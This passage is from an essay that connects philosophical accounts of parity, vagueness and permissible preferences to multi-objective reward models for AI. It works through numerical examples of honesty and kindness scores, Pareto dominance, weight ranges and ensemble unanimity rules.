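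More comparisons should narrow the distribution. A reliable judge who prefers B to A-plus, for example, provides evidence that the weight is below about 0.475. But a narrow distribution doesn't show that a correct weight exists. If judges choose at random whenever a pair is too close to call, a model that assumes one weight will still produce a distribution that keeps narrowing around some value near the middle of the zone. A better check is whether judges keep producing the small-improvement pattern, which no set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce. If they do, the single-score model is wrong about the judgments, even if the distribution is narrow.

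On the vagueness view, data can show which weights are acceptable, but someone has to choose within that range. A legislature that sets the age of adulthood at 18 hasn't discovered when childhood ends, though setting it at 5 would be a mistake. Broome's treatment of the student suggests that the decision should also stay fixed. A model that used a weight of 0.45 today would choose B over A-plus. If it switched to 0.55 tomorrow, it would choose A over B, ending up with A after turning down A-plus. No single weight supports both choices.

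Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, apply the idea of vagueness to the design of AI systems. They argue that mathematical formalism alone can't resolve vagueness about what counts as safe or ethical behaviour in a particular setting. Developers also have to deliberate about the politics of development and the context of deployment, and give the people affected by a system ways to raise problems. This proposal addresses who should decide on a weight, whereas Broome's use of supervaluation explains only why a decision may be needed. The proposal doesn't depend on Broome being right, however, since Raz or Chang could also recommend deliberation where values conflict.

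### What would tell these views apart from parity

An epistemicist, who attributes unranked pairs to ignorance, would normally expect people to leave fewer pairs unranked as they learn more about law and music or get more practice at comparing replies. Someone who finds two options on a par, however, could know everything about both and still deny that either is better. This difference is not a decisive test between the two views, because an epistemicist who relies on margins for error can accept that some ignorance will never go away.

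Chang tests for vagueness by asking whether people who give different answers still seem to have something to argue about. Dorr and colleagues reply that people can also seem to have a real dispute over whether a middling career is good, and "good" is certainly vague. If they are right, people can seem to have a real dispute about A and B whether or not the comparison is vague.

A better test might have one person repeatedly compare B with versions of A that get gradually better. If the person picks at random whenever two options are on a par, each version inside the zone should be chosen about half the time, and that rate should rise only near the edges. Broome's gradation suggests that the rate would rise steadily through the whole zone, and so does ignorance if the person's guesses reflect the chance that each version is better. The experiment would have to analyze each person separately,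 because people's zones begin in different places and averaging over them would make flat stretches look like a gradual rise.

It would also help to ask judges whether it is true that A is better than B. Someone who finds them on a par should say that it is false, a believer in vagueness should say that there is no definite answer, and an epistemicist should say "I don't know". The "incomparable" option that Drago and colleagues offer judges could group all three responses under one label.

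## Many permissible weightings: the formal link between the two literatures

Broome treats each weight on honesty between 0.4 and 0.6 as one way of making "better" precise. Other philosophers use the same kind of range but take each weight to represent a preference that a reasonable person may have. On their view, A and B are unranked because reason permits preferring either, not because anyone is ignorant or "better" is vague. The same idea leads to a formula that covers both a single weighted score and the Pareto order.

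### What reason permits people to prefer

Joshua Gert suggested in 2004 that comparing the value of two options means assessing which preferences between them are rational. Rabinowicz (2008) turns this suggestion into definitions in *Value Relations*.

- Option x is better than y if reason requires people to prefer x to y.
- The two are equally good if reason requires indifference.
- They are on a par if reason permits preferring x to y and also permits preferring y to x.

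Suppose two editors agree on how honest and how kind each reply about the novel is, but one prefers A and the other prefers B. On this account, neither is necessarily mistaken. Everyone must prefer A-plus to A, but it may still be permissible to prefer A-plus to B or B to A-plus. The premises of the small-improvement test can then all be true.

Rabinowicz treats a preference as a disposition to choose, because the definitions would be circular if "preference" meant a judgment that one option is better. He also assumes that the person knows both options, since someone who has read neither reply may be rationally required to have no preference.

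Gert gave each option a range of permissible preference strengths. Under his rule, which Chang rejects, one option is better than another only if its whole range lies above the other's. The replies show a further problem with this rule. If the weight on honesty can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, A's total runs from 6.2 to 6.8 and A-plus's from 6.34 to 6.96. The ranges overlap, so the rule does not rank A-plus above A, even though A-plus has the higher total at every weight. Comparing the ranges leaves out that the same weight applies to both replies. Rabinowicz avoids this problem by starting with permissible orderings of all the options. One option is better than another if it ranks higher in every such ordering.

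He also lets a permissible ordering have gaps, so there are four possible attitudes to a pair of options x and y: preferring x, preferring y, being indifferent, and having no ranking. Any combination of these may be permissible, as long as at least one is, which gives fifteen possible value relations. Four of them count as parity, because both preferring x and preferring y are permissible. Two options are incomparable if having no ranking is the only permissible attitude.

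Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, explain that permissible orderings usually differ because options do better on different criteria and there is more than one admissible way to weigh the criteria. They add that the resulting incommensurability comes in degrees. For example, Einstein and Bach are hard to rank for genius, Einstein and Schumann are a little easier, and Einstein is plainly a greater genius than Salieri. Hájek and Rabinowicz measure the degree by the share of permissible orderings that favour one option, and call an option "almost better" if nearly all of them do.

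If we count all weights from 0.4 to 0.6 equally, a reply with 9.4 for honesty and 5 for kindness beats B on about 97% of them, so it is almost better than B. A designer unsure of the correct weight could get the same percentage, but she would read it as a probability, whereas Hájek and Rabinowicz use it to measure how much support a preference has among reasonable ways of weighing the criteria.

They use "almost better" to resist Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that a huge population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, call the proposal a step forward but argue that it avoids the conclusion only "at great cost". Their criticism concerns the use of degrees in population ethics and does not affect the definition of "better" as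 unanimous preference.

Someone who thinks that "better" is vague can treat the same orderings as sharpenings of the word. On that view, it is true that one of A and B is better or they are equal. If "better" instead means "higher in every permissible ordering", that claim is false. Hájek and Rabinowicz admit that they cannot conclusively rule out the vagueness account. They favour their own account because they think people are free, within limits, to weigh criteria differently.

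Hájek and Rabinowicz's definition conflicts with Comparability, the principle Dorr and colleagues draw from the way comparative words work. Hájek and Rabinowicz reply that their "better" may be a technical term that philosophers need even if ordinary English lacks it. They also describe a possible society where social standing depends only on ancestry. Ancestors stand higher than their descendants, and two people have equal standing only if they have the same ancestors. Most unrelated people would then be unranked in standing, and vagueness would not be the reason. So a language could have comparatives that leave some pairs unranked. Dorr and colleagues could accept this and still deny that "better" is one of them.

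### Chang's objection

Gert presented his account as explaining parity in terms of the three usual relations. Chang answers that we might define every colour by its wavelength, and red would still be as much a colour as blue. She also thinks his definitions apply to too many cases. If two options are incomparable, reason does not favour either, so choosing either is not a mistake, and that may remain so after a small improvement to one of them. Permission to choose either option therefore can't distinguish parity from incomparability.

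Rabinowicz has an answer because his definitions concern preference. When two options are incomparable, people may choose either, but no preference between them is permissible. His answer is weakened, however, by his treatment of preferences as dispositions to choose. Someone who reliably takes the same one of two incomparable options seems to have such a disposition, and it is hard to say why having it would be impermissible. He mentions an alternative view, on which preferring an option involves finding it more appealing. In a later paper, *Value relations: old wine in new barrels*, he treats preference as a difference in how strongly someone favours each option. On either of these views, a person can choose an option without preferring it, so the choice can be permissible even when the preference is not.

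Chang also thinks that how options compare is a different question from how people should respond to them. If "better" means "to be chosen, on pain of having made a mistake", then satisficing, the view that someone may pass over the best option for one that is good enough, is a contradiction. Chang has little sympathy for satisficing, but she doubts that a definition can refute it. Defining "better" in terms of preference instead of choice helps here too, since someone could be rationally required to prefer the best option and still be permitted to settle for less.

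The switch leaves open whether two options are on a par because either preference is permissible, or the reverse. Chang could accept that either preference is permissible whenever two options are on a par, and say that parity explains why. I think she is right that the definitions don't rule this out. The formal results below hold either way, because they require only that the ranking of options matches what all the permissible preferences agree on.

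### From axioms to a set of utilities

Ranking by unanimous agreement is older than the debate about parity. In the 1970s, the economist Amartya Sen proposed ranking one income distribution as more unequal than another when several measures of inequality agreed, and leaving the pair unranked otherwise. He called this taking the intersection of the orderings.

Robert Aumann asked in 1962 what remains of expected utility theory without the completeness axiom. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, quote his view that the axiom is "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". They add that von Neumann and Morgenstern used the axiom but found it "very dubious" as an idealisation. Aumann represented an incomplete preference with a single utility function that respects every preference the person has. But the function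 also ranks the pairs that the person leaves unranked, so one cannot tell from it which pairs those are.

Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok solved this problem in 2004 with a set of functions. Their theorem is about lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes. A coin toss between sending A and sending B is one example. The theorem keeps three assumptions about the relation "at least as good as".

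1. Every lottery is at least as good as itself, and the relation is transitive.
2. Independence holds, as in the reward theorem of Bowling and colleagues.
3. Continuity holds: if each lottery in one sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in another, then the same is true of the lotteries that the two sequences approach.

A relation satisfies these assumptions if and only if there is a set U of utility functions such that

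$$p \succsim q \iff \mathbb{E}_p[u] \ge \mathbb{E}_q[u]\ \text{ for every } u \in U$$

The lottery p is at least as good as q exactly when every utility function in the set gives p at least as high an expected value. If the relation is also complete, one function is enough, as von Neumann and Morgenstern showed.

The proof is geometric. Leonetti (2022) points out in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries* that several other theorems of this kind implicitly use the same strategy.

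1. Write each lottery as a list of probabilities and subtract q from p. The difference records how much more or less likely p makes each outcome.
2. Mixing both lotteries with a third one shrinks the difference but keeps its direction. By independence, the comparison stays the same, so only the direction of the difference matters.
3. Collect every difference that makes p at least as good as q. Independence and transitivity imply that the sum of any two points the same way as another in the collection. The differences therefore generate a convex cone, which in two dimensions is a wedge with its tip at zero.
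4. Continuity ensures that the cone includes its own edges.
5. A closed convex cone is the overlap of a set of half-spaces, each lying on one side of a flat boundary through the tip. A list of numbers, one for each outcome, defines each half-space. The difference lies inside if multiplying it by those numbers and adding up gives at least zero.
6. Each such list is a utility function, and the sum is the expected utility of p minus that of q. So p is at least as good as q exactly when every function in the set agrees.

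Each assumption rules out some preferences. Independence is plausible when "mixing" means leaving the result to chance, but, as McCarthy and colleagues observe, few people's preferences satisfy it for mixtures of coffee, milk and sugar. Continuity rules out lexical priorities, so the theorem does not cover someone who puts honesty strictly first and uses kindness only to break ties.

The result can also fail when the set of possible outcomes is uncountable. Leonetti proves this for lotteries that each have finitely many outcomes, and proves that the result holds for such lotteries when the set is countable. Language models meet this condition because a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length allow only finitely many replies.

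The set U is unique except for changes that don't affect the ranking. For example, adding an average of two functions already in U doesn't affect the ranking, because whenever both functions rank two options the same way, their average does too.

### One formula for scores, gaps and Pareto dominance

The functions in U assign utilities to replies, not weights to honesty and kindness. To get weights, we need one more premise: if a lottery has at least as high an expected score as another on every reward head, it is at least as good. A standard result about linear inequalities then implies that every function in U is a weighted sum of the heads' scores, with no negative weights, plus a constant that makes no difference. After we scale the weights to add up to 1, the condition for one reply to be at least as good as another becomes

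$$x \succsim y \iff \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}(x) \ge \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}(y)\ \text{ for every } \mathbf{w} \in W$$

Here r(x) is the list of scores for reply x, and W is the set of permissible weightings. One reply is better than another if it is at least as good and the reverse does not hold. This definition is slightly looser than Hájek and Rabinowicz's, since it lets the better reply tie with the other under some weightings.

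The extra premise implies that a coin toss between A and B is at least as good as sending C. Someone who judges each reply by its lower score would deny this. A set of weights can't represent that person's view, though it may give the same results for many pairs.

If W contains only one weighting, the formula gives an ordinary scalar reward that ranks every pair. If W contains every non-negative weighting, the formula gives the Pareto order. One weighting then puts all the weight on honesty and another puts all of it on kindness, so no gain on one head can make up for a loss on the other. Sets between these extremes leave some pairs unranked, but fewer than the Pareto order does. The table shows the results when W contains every weight on honesty from 0.4 to 0.6.

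| Reply | Total at a weight of 0.4 | Total at a weight of 0.6 | Compared with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.2 | 6.8 | unranked |
| A-plus | 6.34 | 6.96 | unranked |
| A-large | 7.4 | 8.1 | better |
| B | 6.8 | 6.2 | – |
| C | 6 | 6 | worse |
| D | 2.68 | 3.52 | worse |

Each reply's total changes at a constant rate as the weight changes, so we only need to compare totals at 0.4 and 0.6. A reply that scores higher than another at both weights also scores higher at every weight in between. A scores higher than B at one of these weights and lower at the other, and so does A-plus, so the three replies pass the small-improvement test. But A-large is better than B, and B is better than D, although the Pareto order ranks neither pair.

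We can also calculate how large an improvement has to be. Hold kindness at 5 and let a be the lowest permissible weight on honesty. A reply then beats B if its honesty score is above

$$2 + \frac{3}{a}$$

With a at 0.4, honesty must be above 9.5. If 0.5 is the only permissible weight, honesty above 8 is enough, and A is exactly level with B. With a at 0.3, honesty would have to be above 12 on a ten-point scale, so no reply with a kindness of 5 could beat B. As a approaches zero, the required honesty score grows without limit. This quantifies the claim that a major improvement can break parity when a minor one cannot.

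Every weighting in W ranks every pair, so if x and y are unranked overall, some permissible weighting favours x and another favours y. Rabinowicz would call this parity. The formula therefore cannot represent incomparability as Raz understands it. To do that, we would have to allow permissible orderings that themselves leave friendship and money unranked, and using W with weighted scores assumes there are none.

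### Ordering cones

Engineers already use sets of this kind in vector optimisation, where a designer specifies a cone of differences that count as improvements. One design beats another if the difference between their scores lies in the cone. *Vector Optimization with Gaussian Process Bandits* (Korkmaz, Yıldırım and colleagues, 2024) defines the cone by a list of weightings and requires the difference to have a non-negative weighted total under each, which is the same formula as before. The Pareto order is the special case in which the cone consists of the differences that are non-negative on every objective.

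Their example is a chemical reaction that should have a high yield and produce little waste. A chemist might accept a slightly lower yield for much less waste, or slightly more waste for a much higher yield. Neither trade counts as an improvement under the Pareto order, but both do under a wider cone, which also removes some designs that the Pareto order leaves undominated.

For the replies, the cone is a range of exchange rates between honesty and kindness. Suppose one reply scores one point higher than another on honesty but lower on kindness.

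- If it is behind by less than two-thirds of a point, it is better.
- If it is behind by between two-thirds and one and a half points, the two are unranked.
- If it is behind by more than one and a half points, it is worse.

The same limits apply with honesty and kindness reversed. A-large is 4.5 points ahead of B on honesty and 2 behind on kindness, so it loses about 0.44 points for each point gained and ranks above B. A is 3 points ahead on honesty and 3 behind on kindness, a ratio of 1, which falls inside the band.

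A band of this kind assumes that the permissible rates are the same for small and large differences, and at every level of honesty and kindness. Korkmaz and colleagues call this scaling property "a strong assumption" that each application has to justify. It fits financial markets where transaction costs are proportional to the amount traded. It may not fit kindness, since a reply whose kindness score drops from 2 to 1 might become cruel, while one whose score drops from 9 to 8 is still very kind. The assumption needs a separate defence for scores because scaling a difference in scores changes how honest or kind the reply is, whereas scaling a difference in the theorem about lotteries changes only the probabilities.

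### Wang's ensemble of reward models

Wang proposes a way for an AI system to recognise unranked options by itself. The system would contain several reward models that weight the objectives slightly differently. Following Hájek and Rabinowicz, Wang compares these models to jurors who each hold a permissible view. The system would then apply a unanimity rule.

- If every model favours the same option, the system prefers it.
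- If every model scores the options equally, the system is indifferent.
- If the models favour different options, the system reports a hard choice.

Suppose the system is choosing a holiday for someone who values both low prices and architecture. Lisbon is cheaper, but Barcelona has Gaudí's buildings. One of the system's models gives slightly more weight to price and ranks Lisbon first, while another gives slightly more to architecture and ranks Barcelona first. The models may still disagree after a small discount in Lisbon, so the system passes the small-improvement test.

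Wang rejects policy entropy, a simpler signal that measures how evenly a policy spreads probability over the options. Entropy can be high because the options are equal or because the system is uncertain, so it can't identify a hard choice.

A majority vote among the models would not work either. As the weight on honesty rises, the comparison between two replies can switch direction only once. If the models' weights are spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.6, the reply that wins at 0.5 also wins the vote, so the vote gives the same ranking as a single weighted score and the gaps disappear. With three or more heads, majorities can form a cycle, as in Condorcet's voting paradox. Requiring a larger majority doesn't rule out cycles. Hájek and Rabinowicz show how to arrange 101 options so that each beats the one before it in 99 of 100 orderings, while the last loses to the first in all 100. Requiring unanimity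 does rule out cycles, because unanimous preference is transitive whenever each ordering is.

Wang contrasts the ensemble with robust optimisation, which also considers many weights. Robust optimisation uses a continuous range and assumes that one weight in it is correct but unknown, whereas the ensemble uses separate, precise weightings and assumes that no single one is correct. Using separate weightings instead of a range matters little under a unanimity rule, because models at 0.4 and 0.6 rank the replies exactly as the whole range does.

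The two methods rank the replies differently. Robust optimisation typically chooses the option with the best worst case, which gives each reply a single number and so makes the ranking complete. Over this range, the worst totals are 6.2 for A, 6.2 for B and 6.34 for A-plus, so robust optimisation would treat A and B as equal and choose A-plus over B. The ensemble would leave B unranked against both A and A-plus.

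Wang has not tested the ensemble and expects it to be slower and more expensive than one model. Comparing replies could take little extra computation if all the models share honesty and kindness heads, because the system would score each reply once and then apply several sets of weights. Models trained separately could also disagree because of random differences in training. The system would then report a hard choice when the disagreement came from error, which is the confusion Wang wants to avoid.

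Near-ties are another difficulty. Suppose two replies differ by a comma, and the heads score them 7.01 and 6.99 on honesty, and 6.99 and 7.01 on kindness. The models at 0.4 and 0.6 prefer different replies, each by 0.004 of a point, so the system reports a hard choice. Two models with different weights can both score the replies as tied only if the replies have identical scores on both heads, which will rarely happen with a neural network. The system would need a tolerance below which differences don't count, and someone would have to choose its size.

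Halpern et al. (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train an ensemble of reward functions for a different purpose, which is to make the share of functions that prefer one reply match the share of annotators who prefer it. They report that their training method brings the two shares closer together. This shows that engineers can build an ensemble with a meaningful spread of verdicts. But the spread reflects the preferences annotators actually have rather than those they could reasonably hold. A unanimity rule applied to this ensemble would let one careless annotator's view block a ranking, and a reasonable view that no annotator happened to hold would have no effect.

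### Who decides which weights are permissible?

Wang imagines ethics experts who agree about all the relevant values and are certain that no single set of weights is correct. The example shows that W can contain many weightings even without disagreement or uncertainty. It doesn't show how the experts would find the edges of W. Korkmaz and colleagues avoid this question by assuming that the designer knows the cone in advance.

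The exact edges of the range matter. If the lowest permissible weight on honesty moves from 0.40 to 0.39, the honesty score needed to beat B rises from 9.5 to about 9.69. A reply with 9.6 for honesty and 5 for kindness would then go from better than B to unranked against it. A designer who can't defend a weight of 0.50 against 0.51 will probably find it just as hard to defend an edge at 0.40 against 0.39. But a mistake about an edge has milder consequences than a mistake about a single weight. Moving a single weight from 0.49 to 0.51 reverses the order of A and B, while widening a range can only remove rankings and narrowing it can only add them. Hájek and Rabinowicz also allow the set of permissible weightings to have vague edges.

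One way to find the set of permissible weights is to infer it from comparisons that people are confident about. Hájek and Rabinowicz similarly choose how much importance to give each set of orderings by fitting the numbers to value judgments they already accept. If a judge is sure that A-large is better than B, no weight on honesty below about 0.31 can be permissible, because B would win. If the judge is also sure that A-plus is not better than B, some weight of about 0.475 or less must be permissible. The two judgments place the lower edge of the set between about 0.31 and 0.475, and further comparisons could narrow that range.

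A set fitted this way can predict the judge's verdicts on new replies, but it can't justify the verdicts it was fitted to. Any mistakes in those verdicts also affect the set. If A-plus really is better than B and the judge failed to see it, the fitted range will be too wide.

Whoever sets the range also decides some comparisons for everyone else. Suppose a company lets users choose a weight for honesty, but only between 0.4 and 0.6. Every available setting then ranks B above C. A user who would give honesty a weight of 0.8 ranks C above B, by 6 to 5.6, but cannot express that preference. The company has in effect treated the preference as unreasonable, though the reward heads' scores don't justify doing so.

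## Do the two kinds of gap cover the same pairs?

A company that limits the weight on honesty overrules some of its users. If it sets no limits, it must use the full Pareto order, which leaves B and D unranked because D is slightly more honest. Raz, Chang, Broome and the epistemicists can all agree that B is clearly the better reply, so the Pareto order has at least one gap that none of their theories requires.

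### Easy comparisons that the Pareto order misses

Korkmaz and colleagues use wider ordering cones partly because Pareto dominance never lets a gain on one objective outweigh a loss on another. Wang gives the extreme example of choosing between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. People find this choice easy, but if we score the options on lives saved and on enjoyment, a Pareto method keeps both because each is better on one objective.

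The Pareto order doesn't rank preventing the Holocaust above the cake. An engineer could get the right answer by dropping the enjoyment score, on the ground that cake doesn't matter when millions of lives are at stake, but the engineer would already have compared lives with enjoyment to decide that. Putting lives strictly first in every choice wouldn't work either. Chang describes an emergency-room doctor who could save lives for twenty hours a day but works sixteen and spends some of the remaining time on fine meals. A strict priority for lives would make her meals wrong, even though she hasn't misjudged what a life is worth.

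Wang also argues that Pareto methods cannot distinguish incommensurability from indifference. Suppose a shopper is indifferent between a bundle of three apples and four oranges and a bundle of one apple and seven oranges. Neither bundle dominates the other, because the first has more apples and the second has more oranges. Another shopper might leave the bundles unranked, and a third might prefer the first. The bundles are Pareto-incomparable for all three shoppers, so we cannot infer a shopper's attitude from Pareto incomparability.

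The small-improvement test would normally separate the first two shoppers. If we add half an apple to the first bundle, the indifferent shopper now prefers it, while the shopper with a gap may still have no preference. But the test can't separate them if we apply it to the Pareto order, because the improved bundle still has fewer oranges. Whenever scores can vary continuously, every Pareto-incomparable pair passes the test. If x is behind y on some head, an improvement smaller than that deficit leaves x behind, so the pair stays Pareto-incomparable. An engineer who runs the test on the scores will therefore find a gap whatever people think about the options, so the test is evidence about value only when it is applied to people's judgments.

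Wang makes a similar point about *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025), a study of the freedom annotators have when they compare replies. Buyl and colleagues say that principles conflict over a pair of replies if at least two principles favour different ones, and that an annotator then has to use discretion. Wang objects that such a conflict is essentially Pareto optimality. A principle of maximising apples and a principle of maximising oranges conflict over the two bundles, but that doesn't show whether the shopper faces a hard choice. Wang is right, but the objection does little to weaken the study. Buyl and colleagues need only the weaker claim that the principles don't settle the answer by themselves, which is true even of B and D.

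### How the number of heads changes the gap

*What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues, 2021) calculates how often one of two random options dominates the other. Suppose there are k heads with no exact ties, and each head independently favours x or y with equal probability.

1. The chance that x wins on every head is (1/2)^k, and y has the same chance.
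2. One option therefore dominates the other with probability 2 × (1/2)^k = 2^(1 − k), and the pair is unranked with probability 1 − 2^(1 − k).

Allmendinger and colleagues add that domination becomes more likely when the objectives are positively correlated and less likely when they are negatively correlated. To see how large the effect can be, suppose x's lead on each head is the sum of a part shared by all the heads and a part specific to that head, and that all these parts are independent draws from the same normal distribution centred on zero. The correlation between any two heads is then 0.5. Reply x wins on every head only if the negative of the shared part is lower than all k specific parts. Since the negative of the shared part has the same distribution as the specific parts, it is the lowest of the k + 1 values with probability 1/(k + 1). The other reply has the same chance of winning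 on every head, so one reply dominates with probability 2/(k + 1).

| Number of heads | Unranked pairs, independent heads | Unranked pairs, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 33% |
| 4 | 87.5% | 60% |
| 5 | 93.75% | 67% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 82% |
| 21 | 99.9999% | 91% |

Positive correlation between heads slows the growth of the gap, but even at this level of correlation, ten heads leave about four in five pairs unranked. Negative correlation makes the gap grow faster, and if two heads order every pair in opposite ways, no pair is ranked.

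Real principles can conflict much less often than this. Buyl and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to judge pairs of replies from two safety datasets on 21 principles, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty. The principles conflicted in only 15% to 20% of the pairs, fewer than two independent heads would produce. One likely reason is that the principles overlap, since a cruel reply may also be racist. Another is that GPT-4o could answer that neither reply clearly followed a principle better, in which case that principle can't conflict with the others.

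A reward head almost never gives that answer, because two computed scores are rarely identical. Buyl and colleagues count any difference in score as a reward model's preference for the higher-scoring reply. If 21 reward heads replaced GPT-4o's 21 verdicts, many of the missing verdicts would become tiny score differences in favor of one reply, and the share of conflicts would probably rise well above 20%.

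The count also depends on how engineers divide up the principles. Suppose they replace the kindness head with three heads for tact, sympathy and encouragement, whose scores average to the old kindness score. Reply A scores 5 on all three. A-plus scores 5.6 for tact, 5 for sympathy and 4.7 for encouragement, so its average is still 5.1. But A-plus no longer dominates A, because it scores lower for encouragement.

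A split like this can remove rankings but can't create new ones, because a reply that does at least as well on all three parts also does at least as well on their average. The share of unranked pairs rises from 50% to 87.5% if the three new heads are independent of one another and of honesty, but doesn't change if the three always move together.

This kind of change seems unlikely to affect what the replies are worth, since nobody has rewritten either reply or learned anything new about the person who asked. If Pareto gaps were gaps in value, A-plus would have stopped being better than A because an engineer reorganised the scoring. The split might remind a judge that A-plus is less encouraging, and she might then change her mind. But she could also decide that the extra tact makes up for it, and the Pareto order cannot record that verdict.

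The dependence on counting would matter less if there were a correct list of basic values, with one head for each. But the dispute over whether there is one basic value or several probably depends on how to tell values apart, and Chang reports that philosophers have made little progress on that question. Engineers don't use a standard list either. One of the datasets in the study by Buyl and colleagues has separate human judgments of helpfulness and safety, while the 21 principles come from an earlier project, Collective Constitutional AI.

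Buyl and colleagues expect that adding principles would leave fewer pairs on which every principle is indifferent, but would probably create more conflicts. Removing controversial principles, or making principles more specific, could reduce conflict but might leave more pairs without guidance. Whoever chooses the list of principles or reward heads also has some influence over the result. For example, an engineer can keep an option from being eliminated by adding a head on which it scores highest, because no other option can then dominate it.

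Weighted sums have a milder version of the same problem. If kindness is split into tact, sympathy and encouragement, and each of these gets the same weight as honesty, kindness's share of the total rises from a half to three-quarters. An engineer can correct this by giving honesty a weight of a half and each part of kindness a sixth. Someone who believes in a range of permissible weights can keep the old range for honesty and divide the remaining weight equally among the three parts. The Pareto order can't be corrected this way because it has no weights.

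### Gaps that a single head hides

The Pareto order can also rank pairs that it should leave unranked. Suppose two replies about the novel both score 8 for honesty. One dwells on the years the father gave to the book, and the other suggests printing a few copies for the family. Someone might think that neither reply is kinder and that they are not equally kind, and might still think so after one is slightly improved. On Chang's view, the replies could be on a par in kindness. But the kindness head has to give each reply a number, and if the numbers are 7.1 and 6.9, the first reply dominates the second.

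Many of Chang's examples of parity involve a single covering value, such as creativity in her comparison of Mozart and Michelangelo. A reward model with one head for creativity would have to score one of them higher or score them equally. It couldn't produce a Pareto gap, which requires at least two heads that rank the pair in opposite orders.

A Pareto gap always requires at least two heads, but a gap in value may not require several values. A basic value can have distinct aspects, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this may make incommensurability possible even if there is only one basic value. Chang reports Michael Stocker's view that pleasure has distinct aspects, with the example of a sudden thrill at good news and the slow pleasure of an afternoon on the beach. The encyclopedia cites Chang's suggestion, drawn from John Stuart Mill, that a single value can vary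 in quality as well as quantity.

The annotation data show how hard this error would be to detect. Buyl and colleagues looked at pairs where, according to GPT-4o, at least one principle favoured one reply and none favoured the other, so the favoured reply dominated. Human annotators who stated a preference chose the dominated reply 28.9% of the time in one dataset and 14.4% in the other. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary. Some probably were, but an annotator might also have cared about something missing from the list of principles, or have found the replies on a par under the deciding principle and picked one.

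GPT-4o may also have misapplied the principles. Its overall preferences went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, but that mainly shows that its judgments were consistent with each other. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that judging whether a reply follows even one principle, such as rejecting cruelty, can take discretion. The figures therefore aren't evidence of parity within a value, but they are a reason for caution about treating dominance on a list of principles as final.

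If the kindness head were split into one for comfort and one for practical help, the two replies about the novel could each win on one and go unranked, as they should. But a warm reply that scores 9 for comfort and 5 for practical help would also be unranked against a cold one that scores 1 and 5.1, so the problem with B and D would reappear inside kindness. Each new head would also impose a complete order on its own part of kindness, which could still hide real gaps. Splitting the heads further would hide fewer of these gaps but leave more obvious comparisons unranked, and there is no reason to expect any number of heads to avoid both errors.

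Giving each principle its own head causes the problem. If each head instead gave an overall score under one permissible weighting, Pareto dominance could leave A and B unranked and still rank B above D.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* models incomplete preferences as competing utility functions, so the same distinction matters there. The model will leave B and D unranked if each function measures one principle, but it may rank them if each function is a complete view of which reply is better. With complete views, it could even leave two replies unranked in kindness, if the views differ on which is kinder.

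### One unranked pair, several explanations

The Pareto order and the accounts of Raz, Chang and the defenders of permissible weightings all leave A and B unranked, but they differ on what would happen if a user set the weight on honesty to 0.7.

The engineers would say that only the weight was missing, and that A is now the better reply for that user. Raz would say that the user has made a choice and that the replies are as incomparable as before. Chang would say that the replies had already been compared and were on a par, and that the weight replaces this result with a different one. A defender of permissible weightings would ask whether 0.7 is within the permissible range. If it is, the user may prefer A, but other people may still prefer B.

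An epistemicist would say that 0.7 may simply be wrong, while Broome would treat it as one way of making "better" more precise.

Engineers who see an unranked pair as a sign of missing information will keep collecting comparisons. That makes sense if one set of weights is correct, or if they want to learn what a particular user prefers. If no single set is correct, as Wang's imagined ethics experts believe, more comparisons can show how people choose but not which choice is correct.

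A judge's refusal to choose also doesn't show that the objectives conflict, though Drago and colleagues infer that it does. A judge who finds two equally honest replies on a par in kindness may refuse to choose even though one dominates on the scores. And a judge who compares B with D will normally choose B without hesitation, although the objectives conflict.

### The reply that Pareto methods are only a filter

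Engineers can answer that they meant the Pareto set only as a way to remove bad options, not as a theory of value. Wang accepts that people usually use it this way, and gives an example from medicine. Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies for distributing donor livers in the United States. For each policy, they recorded total deaths, differences in access between regions, transport distances, and how transplants were spread across patients with more and less severe illness. They used the results to identify the dominated policies, and left the choice among the rest to the policy community.

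This answer works for B and D as long as a competent person makes the final choice. Keeping D on the list means that person spends a little more time choosing, but they can still pick B. On this answer, though, an option can be undominated and still be unacceptable. If B and D are the only candidates and a system picks at random from the undominated replies, it will send D half the time, and its designer can't defend that result by saying that D was Pareto-optimal.

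The filter also removes fewer options as the number of objectives grows. Allmendinger and colleagues generated random problems in which each option was a string of ten binary digits. Fewer than 5% of the options were Pareto-optimal with two objectives, about half with seven, and over 99% with twenty. Overlapping principles would slow this growth, but someone with many loosely related principles may still have to choose among nearly all the options. A wider ordering cone could remove more, but someone would first have to decide which trades are acceptable, and the engineers hoped to postpone that decision.

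This argument is least convincing for gaps within a single head. If the filter discards a reply because it scores 6.9 for kindness instead of 7.1, the person making the final choice never sees a reply they might reasonably have chosen. For a filter, that is a worse mistake than keeping D. An engineer could ignore leads smaller than half a point, which would save this reply. But replies that are on a par in kindness may have scores much further apart, because the head has to put comfort and practical help on one scale. A margin wide enough for those pairs would also protect replies that really are less kind.

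Wang's deeper complaint is that no later step in the usual process can identify a hard choice either. In the liver example, people choose a policy next, and they can recognise that two policies are hard to compare. But the policy they adopt then ranks every candidate whenever an organ arrives. One of the policies, for instance, scores patients by medical urgency minus a penalty for distance from the donor hospital. It could give different scores to two patients whose claims are on a par, and it would then rank one above the other even if people had recognised that the policies themselves were hard to compare.

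This seems to be a fault in current practice rather than in keeping the scores apart, since Wang's own ensemble can work from separate honesty and kindness scores. But the ensemble would still miss a gap within kindness if all its members used the same kindness head.

The table compares the positions on each of these points.

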